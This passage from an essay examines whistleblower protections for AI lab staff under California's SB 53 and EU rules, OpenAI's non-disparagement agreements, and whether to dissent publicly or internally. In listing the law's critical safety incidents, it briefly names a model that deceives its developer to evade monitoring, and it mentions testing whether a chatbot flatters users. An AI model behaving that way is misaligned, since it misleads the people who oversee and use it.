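| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances |

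SB 53 forbids developers to punish people for making these reports or to ban the reports by contract. It defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* lists, among them, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The law could cover an engineer responsible for monitoring models, but it probably doesn't cover someone who tests whether ChatGPT flatters its users. A report about adult mode would hardly count as a report about catastrophic risk.

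Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls this definition of a covered employee too narrow. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls its scope ambiguous, but adds that every employee is protected when reporting a violation of SB 53 itself. Both protections apply only to people whose employment contract is under California law.

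A large developer breaks the law when it breaches its own safety framework, so a dissenter has a reason to look for a broken rule. A tester who reports that the company skipped a promised evaluation doesn't need to belong to the smaller group or show that the model could cause a catastrophe. The report still can't stop a launch by itself, because the law lets the attorney general seek a fine but gives them no general power to approve models.

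The law also requires large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and give its officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). McCauley learned of Microsoft's unapproved GPT-4 test only by chance, and quarterly summaries should make directors less dependent on chance. But if testers have a week with a model, the company could release it long before the next summary reaches the board.

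If a company retaliates, the employee can sue and recover legal fees if they win, though lawsuits are slow. The employee first has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. So if the company gives an unrelated reason for a dismissal, the employee doesn't have to prove that the reason is invented. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* explains that damages can cover equity an employee forfeits by being dismissed before it vests.

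The EU rules cover more kinds of people and require employers to justify a dismissal that follows a report. They can protect someone who goes public after an authority fails to act in time, or when the public is in imminent danger. It is less clear whether a researcher in San Francisco could rely on them. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which would extend protection to AI workers in every state.

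### The agreements that kept former staff quiet

Some labs also restricted what people could say after they left. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to disparage the company or mention that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI the month before, refused to sign its exit agreement. He believed this would cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it to do so, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had Altman's signature, though the signature doesn't prove that he had read them closely. Within days, OpenAI told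 former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

Publicity almost certainly caused this change, since OpenAI had used the agreements for years and dropped them within about a week of the first report. The demand was also easy to meet, because releasing people from the agreements delayed no product, while keeping them made OpenAI look as if it had something to hide. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included similar clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

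The labs have since described their internal channels more fully. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and runs an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously and ruled out non-disparagement terms that would stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. A company policy is weaker than a law because the company can rewrite it. SB 53 now bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it does not protect reports to journalists.

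### Speaking publicly or working inside

People who worry about the same risks disagree about whether a dissenter should criticise their lab in public. Those who favour working inside point out that an employee can still improve a test, argue for a safer training method or talk to the executive who will decide. If safety researchers keep causing bad headlines, senior managers may treat all of them as troublemakers, including those who said nothing. A frank message on a company-wide channel can reach the colleagues who matter without embarrassing anyone.

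Even mild public criticism can bring a reaction. In October 2023, while still a director, Toner co-wrote a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's products. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, Altman asked to speak to her about it because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. His concern was understandable, but a similar request might deter a junior employee from publishing again.

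The case for speaking publicly is that outsiders draw conclusions from silence. If a lab's safety researchers give cheerful interviews about their work and never mention that they think the industry is moving too fast, politicians will reasonably assume that the experts have the risks under control. Insiders who say otherwise also make it easier for the next person to speak up, much as one ally did for Asch's subjects. On this view, an employee who can keep their job only by hiding a serious concern gives the lab a reputation for safety it hasn't earned.

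The OpenAI cases suggest that what gives a dissenter leverage depends on how much authority they have. Murati said she got a model reviewed, and the Safety and Security Committee got two delays, both without publicity at the time. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring in 2026 had no such authority, and they said nothing changed. Former staff, who had no formal power, got the non-disparagement terms removed once the press took an interest. These are only a few cases, and outsiders would be least likely to hear about a junior employee who succeeded internally.

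Going public also works badly when a release is close. A newspaper may need weeks to confirm a story, and by then the model is available. A tester with only a few days can do better by telling the responsible executive in writing that launching without a promised test would breach the company's framework, and that the tester would have to report the breach. The executive can avoid the report by running the test, which may be faster than disputing the warning.
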